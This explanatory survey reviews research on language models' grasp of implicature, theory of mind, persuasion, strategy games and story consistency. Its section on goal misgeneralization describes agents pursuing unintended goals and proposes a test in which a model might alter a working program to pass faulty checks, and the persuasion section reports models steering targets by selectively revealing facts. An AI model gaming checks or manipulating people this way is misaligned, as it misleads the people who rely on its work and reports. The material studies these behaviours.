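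In 30 of 40 reasoning models with openly available weights, more reasoning made answers significantly more literal for "some", for "or", or for both. In four models, answers became less literal. The table shows how more reasoning changed the percentage of pragmatic answers for "some" and "or", and the accuracy on indirect answers like Juan's. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

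| | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5* |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −16.7* | −22.2 | +10.5 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6* | +2.5* |

Claude's increases depended on the format. More reasoning made Claude more literal too when the question had three possible answers and asked whether "not all" follows from the sentence. DeepSeek-V4 became more pragmatic about "some" in the yes-or-no format. The gains on indirect answers in the table are mostly uncertain, but Qwen3-8B improved by 17.5 points on another set of indirect answers. More reasoning also made several sizes of Qwen3 better at figurative language.

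Kou and colleagues cut off a model's written reasoning at various points and made it answer, to find out when its answers changed. Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer about "some" 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% after the full reasoning. The model could produce the pragmatic reading, but its answer usually changed while it was checking what the sentence strictly entails. In one test, taking the answer after 128 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on "some" and "or" from 1.2% to only 20.5%.

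Training seems to affect how often models give pragmatic answers, though not uniformly. Without any reasoning, the base version of OLMo-3 gave the pragmatic answer about "some" 75.6% of the time. This rate fell to 39.7% after fine-tuning on written reasoning, but was 78.2% when the same base model was instead trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. In another model family, a model fine-tuned on written reasoning was more pragmatic than its base.

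A literal answer is not always a mistake, since "some" is logically compatible with "all" and the test sentences came with little context. Reading literally matters more when a programmer tells an assistant that some of the tests failed. A literal assistant will allow for the possibility that all of them failed, when the programmer probably meant that some passed.

Kou and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which adults judged sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals," but they tested no people themselves. People who rejected the sentence because all elephants are mammals took longer to respond, and people rejected it less often under time pressure. On the usual interpretation, which other researchers dispute, effort makes people more pragmatic, whereas it makes most of these models more literal. The comparison is also loose, because a person who wrote a page of reasoning about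 "some" might also settle on the literal reading.

People also draw some kinds of implicature more readily than others. In an experiment with 285 people, *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) found that participants chose the pragmatic interpretation less often when a speaker said too much than when a speaker said too little, said something irrelevant or used an unusual phrase. A model that misses what a speaker implies by saying too much may therefore be making a mistake that is common among people too.

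Some of the phenomena that separated models from people in 2022 are no longer good candidates for a lasting gap. Irony is one, because GPT-4o could already match people on it with a suitable prompt. The best current candidates are the interpretations of "some" and "or" that models give after long reasoning, though a direct comparison with people is missing. Models and people also interpreted exaggerated numbers differently in 2025. Sato and colleagues' success with irony does not show whether models have caught up on humour.

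### Intentions or familiar patterns?

If Juan answers Esther's invitation by mentioning work, a model may correctly conclude that he is declining. It may have worked out what he wanted Esther to believe, or it may have matched a familiar pattern, since people in stories often turn down invitations this way. Researchers disagree about which of these a correct answer shows.

Hu and colleagues explain how a model could learn such patterns. If a character in a story remarks that it is cold, the next sentence may describe someone closing the window. The model can then connect the remark with the action without representing what the speaker wanted. White lies are harder to explain this way, because stories rarely say why someone told one, though they may mention how the characters felt. GPT-4o answered 97% of the white-lie items correctly, but the items had been online for years, so some may have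 been in its training data.

Training experiments suggest that models learn more than a list of phrases. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, fine-tuned small models on indirect answers with written explanations of what each one implied. This raised accuracy by 11.12 percentage points more than training on the right answers alone. The models also did 16.10% better on two kinds of task absent from the fine-tuning data, presupposition and deixis. Presupposition is what a sentence takes for granted, as "Sam stopped smoking" takes for granted that he used to smoke. Deixis is the use of words such as "here" and "tomorrow", whose reference depends on who is speaking, where and when. The models evidently learned something from the explanations that transferred, but it could have been a general tendency to look beyond the literal words.

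People may not always reason about a speaker's intention either. Hu and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know when people reason explicitly about what a speaker has in mind and when they use rules of thumb that take less effort. Few people need to think about someone's beliefs to understand "Can you pass the salt?" So evidence that a model relies on patterns would not by itself show that it understands language differently from people.

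An experimenter could get closer to an answer by keeping the words the same and changing only what the speaker knows. If a teacher who has marked every paper says "some students passed", a listener should infer that not all did. The inference should be much weaker if she has marked only half. A listener who has only learned that "some" means "not all" would draw the same conclusion both times. Passing this test would not prove that a model represents intentions, but it would rule out that the model relies only on a fixed link between "some" and "not all".

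### Are human theories the wrong measure?

Gvoždiak objects to measuring language models against Grice's theory at all. The theory assumes rational speakers who cooperate and care about truth, whereas a language model produces probable words, so he thinks tests based on Grice's maxims have a built-in bias. He prefers probabilistic theories, especially the rational speech act model, because they treat meaning as a matter of degree and communication as choosing the best available words.

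The objection is weaker for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning rewards replies that people find useful as well as probable words. Ruis and colleagues' results suggest that this training matters a great deal for implicature. The rational speech act model is no less human-centred than Grice's theory, since it also describes a cooperative speaker and a listener who expects cooperation. Gvoždiak himself says the model rests on a cooperative and rational view of communication.

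There is also a practical reason to judge a model's answers by human interpretations. The people who use an assistant mean things in the human way, whatever happens inside it. If a student writes "I don't know how to start this assignment" and the assistant only expresses sympathy, it has not given her the help she wanted.

The maxims are a poorer guide to how the model reached its answer. Gvoždiak cites work by McCoy and colleagues, who found that language models do better on tasks that are common in their training data and on answers that are more probable as text, even when the task is no harder in itself. A test designed around the maxims could miss this effect. Researchers could test for it by comparing how well a model understands common and rare ways of turning down an invitation that people find equally easy to understand. If the model did much worse on the rare ones, it would be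 relying on familiarity in a way that people do not.

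## Understanding what other agents want and believe

People's words can help others work out what they want, as when someone turns down an invitation, but people can also judge aims from actions alone, as when they watch someone cross a kitchen. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about, such as having a cup of tea. A belief is something the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly, such as that the tea is in the left-hand cupboard. An intention is a goal the agent has settled on pursuing in a particular way, such as by opening that cupboard now. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute such states to others and use them to predict or influence what they do.

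The same goal leads to different actions in different surroundings, so remembering what people did before is not enough to understand what they are doing in a new place.

### Working backwards from actions

Planning goes from a goal to actions. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that observers reverse this process. An observer considers how likely the actions would be under each possible goal, and how likely each goal was to begin with. For a goal $g$ and actions $a$,

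$$P(g \mid a) \propto P(a \mid g)\,P(g)$$

Suppose Maya enters a kitchen wanting either tea (goal A) or juice (goal B), and both are equally likely. She steps towards the kettle. She would do this with probability 0.8 if she wanted tea and 0.3 if she wanted juice, since the fridge is in roughly the same direction. The probability that she wants tea is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

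If she takes a second step with the same probabilities, it rises to $0.8^2/(0.8^2+0.3^2)$, or about 0.88.

The step probabilities come from the assumption that people usually take efficient routes to what they want, so the method also works in a kitchen the observer has never seen. If someone moves the kettle, the observer can work out the efficient routes again, whereas a rule such as "people who turn left want tea" would fail. In the 2009 experiments, people watched animated figures move through simple mazes, and their judgements about the figures' goals closely matched the model's.

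Beliefs complicate the inference. If Maya opens an empty cupboard, she may want something other than tea, or she may want tea and not know that someone has moved it. The observer has to consider combinations of goals and beliefs, because one action can be evidence about both.

### Infants and three-second videos

Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues (2021) based the Baby Intuitions Benchmark on experiments with infants, who tend to look longer at events they did not expect. In one task, a simple shape repeatedly moves to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. An observer who thinks the shape wants that object will expect it to go to the object's new location, while one who has only learned the route will expect it to go to the old location. The researchers measured a network's surprise by the size of its prediction error.

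In 2023, Stojnić and colleagues compared 11-month-old infants with neural networks on a benchmark of animated shapes. The infants expected the shapes to pursue objects, not places, and to take efficient paths. The networks did not reproduce these expectations. However, the infants had watched people for 11 months, while the networks had learned from the benchmark's own animations. The result also predates today's large models that can process video.

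In 2025, Johns Hopkins University researchers made a broader comparison, testing more than 350 image, video and language models against human judgments. People watched three-second clips and rated features of the social scene. The clips showed people interacting, doing things side by side or acting independently. The human raters largely agreed with one another, but the models did not match their ratings. Language models came closer than video models, but they worked from captions written by people, who had already picked out what mattered in the scene. The video models' difficulty may therefore lie in recognizing the interaction as much as in reasoning about it.

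### The false-belief test

An observer can often guess an agent's goal without considering that the agent may be mistaken. The false-belief test was designed to require the observer to consider that possibility. In one version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves the marble to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look when she returns. They usually begin to answer "the basket" at about age four, while younger children tend to choose the box, where the marble really is. Another version uses a container with a misleading label, and in second-order versions children are asked what one character thinks another believes.

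*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites two requirements for a valid theory of mind test: the character's mental state has to differ from the solver's own, and the test should not be passable by a simpler process. Sally's story meets the first requirement but perhaps not the second. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that a solver could pass with the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", without attributing any belief to Sally.

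Language models improved quickly on these tests. In 2023, van Duijn and colleagues found that most of the 11 models they tested did worse than children aged seven to ten. Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT models and Llama 2 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tasks, including false beliefs, hints, irony and faux pas. GPT-4 matched or beat people on most of them but had trouble with faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realizing it. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker didn't know but avoided committing to an answer.

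The stories were famous, however, and Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to them could make an earlier OpenAI model fail. One change made the mislabeled container transparent. The character could then see the contents and had no reason to trust the label, but the model still answered as if she believed it.

### Reasoning models and altered stories

De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes because the originals could have been in later models' training data. Each of seven stories had two questions. A model got full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half marks if its reasoning came close or it later corrected itself. The table gives the percentage of available marks and shows two stories about a flower separately.

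| | Five other stories | Two flower stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 25 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70 | 0 |

In one of the five, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude said that Jake believed the box contained shoes, but when asked why, it noted that he had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the model already had the ability and that reasoning helps it find the right answer more reliably. Ten questions are too few to measure how much reasoning helps, but the result points in the same direction as the larger robustness tests described earlier.

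The flower stories are harder to interpret. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. The intended answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. Every model said he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the solver needs to picture the room. Claude's reasoning suggests a simpler explanation. It called the story a "classic false belief task" and gave the answer that would be right if the flower were hidden. Models made the same kind of mistake on the altered riddles.

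People might not do much better. The story says Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and the question "Adu will look for the flower on the..." suggests he has to search. A person might reasonably take it to ask where he will look first. De Haan and colleagues didn't test people, so the flower stories don't establish a gap between people and models.

Results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2025), which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, give stronger evidence that models overuse the false-belief pattern. One benchmark included both characters with false beliefs and characters with true ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

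| | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 |
| o1-preview | 100 | 36 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on questions about false beliefs but much worse on those about true beliefs, and its average score was the same at high effort as at low effort. A test with only false beliefs would have shown a large improvement. With more effort, however, o1 improved on true beliefs and stayed above 95% on false ones.

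### Stating a belief and acting on it

A solver may correctly identify what someone believes and still fail to use that information. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes explicit theory of mind, which is recognizing a mental state, from applied theory of mind, which is using it to predict or judge behaviour. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. An explicit question is whether she knows that the milk is sour. Applied questions are whether she will pay for it and whether paying would be reasonable.

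On a benchmark with matched questions of these three types, Llama-3.1-8B recognized the mental state 99.4% of the time, but predicted behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged it correctly 26.2% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model usually chose the wrong answer, probably because it predicted what someone who knew all the facts in the story would do.

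Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Also training it briefly on a related question and its answer raised the score to 69.7%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that part of the gap is recoverable, so the ordinary test understates what the model can achieve, but that this does not prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed. The reminder itself accounts for part of the gain, and 69.7% is still not far above guessing. Putting the related question in the prompt instead of training on it raised the behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered the judgement score to 14.0%, so the model did not improve at both uses of the same belief.

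The gap also varied by benchmark. It was at most 8.5 points on another benchmark, and on a third, which covers beliefs that change over time, Qwen-2.5-7B did better on the applied questions. The study tested only three fairly small open-weight models and did not compare them with humans.

### Planning what someone else will believe

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested larger models on a more active task. The model had to cause a character to hold a particular belief, rather than say what the character believes. For example, Olivia should end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. One solution is to move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception while she is away. Harder tasks combined several goals or involved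 beliefs about other people's beliefs.

Forty people did the same tasks by dragging figures and objects around a screen, after passing two practice tasks. The models did the tasks in text. For each task, the researchers also wrote an ordinary story with questions about the same beliefs. The table gives the percentage of the 440 false-belief tasks that each completed, calculated from the published counts and differences.

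| | Answering questions | Creating the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| People | not tested | 54.8 |

Three of these models were much better at answering questions about beliefs than at creating them. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, though not on the same tasks. It completed 74 tasks but failed the question versions of them, and did the reverse on 62 others. A gap between stating and using beliefs is common among 2025 models, but not inevitable.

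The human score may understate people's ability. People did unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot, so the researchers added the pictures, but unfamiliarity with the task may still have held some of them back. Creating false beliefs was harder than creating true ones for both people and models.

Slater and colleagues also report that models' scores varied more than people's across five settings, such as a hotel and a wedding reception. They suggest that models may rely more on associations with words. For GPT-5, the variation is weak evidence of this, because its scores varied by about as much as luck alone would produce. Each setting had 88 false-belief tasks, so the scores of a system with an 80% chance of success on every task would vary by about 4 percentage points between settings.

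The rooms also made one part of theory of mind easy. Characters believed exactly what they had seen and went wherever the player sent them. With real people, a planner often has to find out what they know and want first. Moore and colleagues built a persuasion game around this problem. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals, each of which affects three things, such as how fast AI develops and how much the public trusts it. The target doesn't know four of these nine effects. If the persuader reveals the right two, the target will choose the proposal the persuader wants, but if the persuader reveals all four, the target will choose a different one.

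In one condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other, the persuader had to ask for this information. The target was a bot that considered only the facts, a person playing an assigned role, or a person with their own views. The table shows the success rates of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders, in percent.

| Target | Target's mind | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
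| Bot | Hidden | 6 | 29 |
| Bot | Shown | 65 | 22 |
| Person in a role | Hidden | 51 | 34 |
| Person in a role | Shown | 66 | 35 |
| Person with own views | Hidden | 43 | 37 |
| Person with own views | Shown | 94 | 54 |

When the bot's mind was hidden, o3 did no better than revealing facts at random, which would persuade the bot about 7.5% of the time at best. It asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts. When it could see the bot's mind, it did much better than people, so it could work out which facts to reveal once it had the information. It had trouble getting that information and waiting for it before revealing facts.

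People did no better when they could see the bot's mind, even though they no longer needed to ask. Many of their failures must therefore have had another cause, perhaps the effort of comparing nine effects at once.

When the targets were human, o3 matched or beat human persuaders. When the role-players' mental states were hidden from o3, it persuaded 51% of them, but Moore and colleagues found that what it told them would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. The human targets' choices were never worse for them than the bot's, so irrationality alone doesn't explain the difference. When two options seemed equally good, the bot kept its first choice, while a person might agree to the persuader's. People also volunteered information that the bot gave only when asked.

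Success at persuading people is therefore poor evidence of theory of mind, whether the persuader is a person or a model. Failure with the bot is not conclusive either, because Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have had trouble planning several steps ahead or dealing with an unusually unhelpful partner. The samples for human targets are also small, with the 94% coming from only 18 games. GPT-5's success at moving characters between rooms does not show how it would do at persuasion, because that task gave it all the information it needed.

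### Games against an opponent

Games can also test whether a player uses beliefs about someone else. Suppose a player has chosen rock several times in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who tracks those choices will play paper. If the first player expects this, they will play scissors, and an opponent who expects that will play rock. Each step adds a level of reasoning about what the other player thinks.

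*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 251 people and several models on two such games. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and models played 150 rounds as the employee, against a program that anticipated how they would respond to it. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points per round, not significantly different from people's 27. DeepSeek averaged 18.0 because it shirked almost every time.

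Asking DeepSeek to predict the employer's next move before each choice raised its average earnings to 25.1, but its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with this prompt, although its predictions were worse than chance. Sohail and colleagues describe DeepSeek's change as a shift towards more strategic reasoning, but part of the gain may have come from no longer making the same choice every round. GPT-4.1 is a better example of the benefit of predicting, since it predicted the employer's moves better than chance and earned about as much as people did.

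In the second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponents were programs that reasoned at one of three levels. GPT-5 outscored people against all three. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell sharply. People had at most three seconds for each choice and played all three opponents in one session. Each run of GPT-5 faced a single opponent, received the history of the game as text and could reason before every move. The result shows that GPT-5 can exploit an opponent that follows a consistent strategy, but people with paper and more time might do so too.

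The researchers also fitted mathematical models of strategic thinking to the choices, and models that included a player's beliefs about the opponent described both people and GPT-5 well. A good fit does not show that either thought about an opponent's mind, because the opponents were programs and a player who found a pattern in their moves could make the same choices.

### Tracking minds or tracking events

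If a story has a hundred events, a solver may answer a question about a character's belief incorrectly because it lost track of who was where, not because it failed to reason about minds. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) introduced StorySim, a program that generates stories in which characters move between rooms, and used it to separate these two problems. A later version of the paper includes models from 2026.

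In a typical story, Bob, Charlie and Alice meet in one room. Charlie and Alice later meet somewhere else, and then Alice moves again by herself. The belief question is "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" A matched question about where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her has the same answer but does not mention beliefs. A third version replaces the people with objects that someone moves around.

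Getachew and Saparov report that all the models did far worse on questions about beliefs than on questions about events in the same 100-event stories. GPT-5.4 scored only 9 points higher than GPT-4 on the belief questions. But they also report that the Qwen 3.5 models did about equally well on all three versions, so the first claim can't be true of every model. If a model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, its errors probably come from trouble following the events, but if it is less accurate on beliefs, something else must be making those questions harder.

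The difficulty with the belief question need not come from reasoning about minds. The event question specifies which moment to look for, when all three characters were together, while the belief question requires the solver to work that out. GPT-4 had similar trouble with the shuffled alphabets, where it had to spot the relation "next" by itself. A fairer control would ask about an outdated record that involves no mind, such as a camera's last photograph of Alice, taken in the kitchen. Answering "Where does the photograph show Alice?" also requires finding the right moment and ignoring later ones.

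Twelve students each answered 50 StorySim belief questions and averaged 96%. Their stories may have been shorter than the 100-event ones, so this figure may not be directly comparable to the models' scores. People would probably find 100 movements hard to follow without notes.

Familiarity helped the models even in short stories. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on a five-event copy of the Sally story, but on random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87%. Story length therefore doesn't explain all the errors.

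### When a system's own goal does not carry over

A system can understand someone else's goal without having the goal its developers intended. For example, a program could correctly infer that its user wants a coin and still not try to get it. Goal misgeneralization is a failure to have the intended goal. The trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something else.

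In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent kept its ability to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The formula for inferring goals shows why the problem was invisible during training. Suppose an observer thinks that "get the coin" and "reach the end" are equally likely to be the agent's goal. In the training levels both goals lead to the same actions, so the probability of each stays at 0.5 even after a thousand levels. Then the agent plays a level with the coin somewhere else and runs past it. If the agent would do this with probability 0.9 if its goal is to reach the end and 0.05 if its goal is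 to get the coin, this one level raises the probability of "reach the end" to $0.9/(0.9+0.05)$, or about 0.95.

"Goal" here means what the agent's behaviour tends to achieve, and doesn't imply that the network has anything like a human wish. The agent's mistake is similar to that of the shopper who assumes dark avocados are ripe. Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. But a developer can only do this after thinking of the other goal the agent might learn.

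Shah and colleagues (2022) described a similar case in DeepMind's language model Gopher. Its prompt contained examples in which an assistant asked for the values of unknown variables and then calculated the result of an expression. When a new expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked an unnecessary question before giving the answer. It had learned to ask questions as part of the task, although they were only a means to the calculation. The parallel to CoinRun is looser because Gopher picked up this behavior from examples in a prompt, not from training with rewards.

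The persuasion and room-moving tests of 2026 state the goal in the prompt, so they measure how well a model pursues a goal it has been given and don't settle whether newer models have this problem. To test for goal misgeneralization in a recent model, researchers could train it on tasks in which two goals always coincide, such as fixing a program and making its automatic checks pass, and then give it a program whose checks are wrong. If the model repaired both the checks and the program, the intended goal would have carried over. If it instead skilfully changed a working program to satisfy the faulty checks, its programming skill would have carried over without the intended goal.

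## Narrative structure: following and keeping a story together

A reader also has to follow characters' goals and mistaken beliefs as events change the situation. False-belief stories and StorySim test part of this, often with little plot. In a full story, the reader also has to work out what caused what, why the characters act as they do and how their conflict ends.

### Events, causes and motives

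The events of a story are distinct from the way someone tells them. A detective novel may open with a body and describe the murder only in its last chapter. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) calls the events in order of time the "fabula" and their presentation the "discourse". Readers get only the discourse and have to reconstruct the fabula from it. Some plots are regular enough for a simple program to assemble. The survey describes a fairy-tale generator, written by the linguist Joseph Grimes around 1960, that picked from 31 stock events, such as the hero leaving home, and put them in the usual order.

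Events form a causal chain when earlier ones cause later ones or make them possible. Motives explain why characters act, and the resolution ends the main conflict. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) mentions a fairy tale in which a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep and he chases a prince. The waking makes the chase possible. Two stories can share such a chain without sharing any characters or objects, as the fortress story and the tumour problem did. Structure mapping describes how people match such stories.

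To follow a story, a reader has to build a picture of its world and update it after each event. A model can answer a question about Paris by drawing on thousands of texts that agree, but whether a dragon in a story is awake depends on that story alone, and the answer may change halfway through. Readers can fill gaps with real-world knowledge, such as the fact that a sleeping animal can't chase anyone, but some of that knowledge may not apply in a story where, for example, horses talk. Knowing how fairy tales usually go also helps, but it isn't enough to work out where the dragon is at a given point.

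### What counts as a continuity error

A continuity error is a statement that contradicts what the rest of the story has established. Ahuja and colleagues define it formally. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of propositions that are true in a story $f$. A proposition $\phi_e$ in the story is a continuity error if

$$\text{isTrue}(f,\ \mathcal{F}\setminus\{\phi_e\}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{isTrue}(f,\ \neg\phi_e)$$

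This means that a reader who sets $\phi_e$ aside can conclude from the rest of the story that $\phi_e$ is false. A fuller version also lets the reader use ordinary beliefs about the world that hold in the story.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku summarized a tale about a dragon, it left out the dragon waking up. In the summary, the dragon is in a year-long sleep and then chases the prince. Readers assume that a state lasts until something ends it and that sleepers don't chase people, so the rest of the summary implies that the dragon does not chase the prince. This makes the chase a continuity error. In the original, the dragon wakes before the chase, so there is no contradiction.

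Every sentence in this part of the summary is true of the original story, so checking the sentences one at a time would reveal no mistake. The contradiction comes from what the summary leaves out between them.

The definition does not specify which statement is wrong. A reader could equally disregard the dragon's sleep and conclude from the chase that it was awake. Test-makers usually treat the earlier statement as the fact and the later one as the error. A generous reader may also assume that the dragon had woken up, so whether a gap counts as an error depends partly on how easily readers can fill it. Human authors make continuity errors too. Ahuja and colleagues cite a well-known case from the Sherlock Holmes stories, which put Dr Watson's war wound on different parts of his body.

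### Errors planted in old stories

To test whether models notice such errors, Ahuja and colleagues built a benchmark called FlawedFictions from fairy tales, myths and other short stories. GPT-4o divided each story into three acts and listed facts that the first act established. GPT-4-turbo then rewrote the story as if one of those facts were false, and the researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, a sailor might have lost an eye in the original first act, yet he looks through a telescope with both eyes in the rewritten third act.

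GPT-4o discarded stories in which the change did not seem to cause a contradiction, and at least three people checked each of the rest. They accepted 207 of about 300. The test combined these with 207 unaltered stories, and the 414 stories averaged 731 words. A second set had 200 fairy tales, which averaged 2,703 words.

The table gives some of the scores. The first and last columns show how often the reader correctly said whether a story contained an error. For the middle column, the reader also had to point to the right sentences when there was an error.

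| | Short stories | Short stories, error located | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.76 | 0.68 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The best model on short stories therefore matched people, while the best model on longer ones scored not far above guessing. The human figure comes from nine undergraduates studying English, who gave three answers to each of 50 stories, so it could easily be off by 7 points or more. It covers only the short stories, so it is unknown how far people's accuracy would have dropped on the longer ones.

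Extra reasoning did not improve o1's accuracy on the short stories, which was 0.71 at low effort and 0.69 at high effort. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong suspicion and kept pursuing it. Models also have much more to check in the longer stories, which have nearly four times as many words as the short ones but about 14 times as many pairs of sentences that could conflict.

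Comparing pairs of sentences is not enough. A program that looked for two sentences that contradict each other scored 0.53 on the short stories and almost never located the error. "The dragon was asleep" and "the dragon chased the prince" look contradictory, but they are compatible if someone wakes the dragon in between.

People and models made different mistakes. Models often misread motives, for example by reporting an inconsistency when a character was bluffing or only pretending to be kind. They miscounted the surviving characters and sometimes treated the magic in a fairy tale as a logical flaw. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged an inconsistency when a character who "will not try any suit more than once" tried on several suits. People rarely made these mistakes but mostly overlooked details, so they missed more real inconsistencies and reported fewer false ones.

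The original tales are old and freely available online, which weakens the test. The planted errors are new, but a model that has memorized the original might detect that the ending has changed without detecting any contradiction within the story. Changing the same fact consistently in all three acts would check for this, because a model that relied on memory would flag those stories as wrong too.

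Ahuja and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second step to check its findings, to look for errors in stories that models had written. It flagged 31% of one set of original fairy tales and at least 45% of the models' summaries of them. In another set, it flagged 14% of the originals and between 27% and 53% of the models' retellings in a modern setting. In one retelling, a horse talks to its owner in the modern world and nobody is surprised. The detector was right only 74% of the time on the short stories, and many of its objections to the originals must be false alarms. The increases from the originals to the models' versions are better evidence than the rates, though magic in a modern city may also cause more false alarms.

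### Solving detective cases

FlawedFictions tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and later models did much better on another kind of story. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) adapted a tabletop detective game. The player reads the introduction to a case and a few questions, such as how the victim died, then visits about 15 locations in any order. Each location adds a short text with possible clues, and the player answers the questions again after every visit. The texts are sold only on paper, so they are unlikely to be in any training data.

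GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 0 to 3, and its grades agreed with those of human graders almost as often as the human graders agreed with each other. The overall score averages the final answers with the answers given along the way, so solving a case early raises the score. Over nine months of 2025, the best models rose from the lowest quarter of the human range to about the top 5%. About half of the improvement came in a jump with reasoning models.

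The human range comes from five computer science students, who averaged 1.43. GPT-5 scored 2.10, higher than all five students. That would put it at the 98th percentile if human scores follow a bell curve, but because there were few people and questions, Leelawat and Griffin are 95% confident only that GPT-5 is at the 86th percentile or higher.

Most of GPT-5's lead over the best student came from its early answers. Its final answers averaged 2.41 and the student's 2.30, while the averages over the whole case were 1.79 and 1.29. GPT-5 was already ahead of the average student after the introduction, when there was little evidence. A reader who knows many detective stories can guess what a foaming mouth and a recent purchase of strychnine mean, but that is a different skill from combining clues from 15 locations.

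GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both did worse than the students on longer cases, which ran to about 4,000 words. Ordinary forgetting can't explain this, because the prompt repeated the full text of every location the model had visited. The students could also reread everything and take notes, and they typically spent an hour on each case.

### Writing a long story without contradictions

Writing a story is harder than following one, because every new sentence has to fit everything before it. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. An automatic checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini looked for contradictions and quoted the two conflicting passages for each one. The table shows how many contradictions it found per 10,000 words.

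| | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 |

GPT-5 made about one detected error in every 11 stories. Li and colleagues had a model plant 1,000 errors in 200 stories to measure how many the checker misses. The checker found 55% of the planted errors, and 88% of its reports were correct. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, GPT-5's true rate would be closer to 0.18 per 10,000 words, which is still low.

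Two professional writers found only 17% of the planted errors, far fewer than the checker. But they received a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, and an editor with a week and a notebook might do much better. The main comparison also covers only machine-written stories, so it can't show whether GPT-5 contradicts itself more or less often than a novelist would.

Most contradictions concerned factual details or the order of events. Errors of geography were the furthest from the facts they contradicted, with an average gap of 31% of the story, or about 2,800 words in a story as long as GPT-5's. Errors in the narrator's point of view were much closer, with a gap of 5%.

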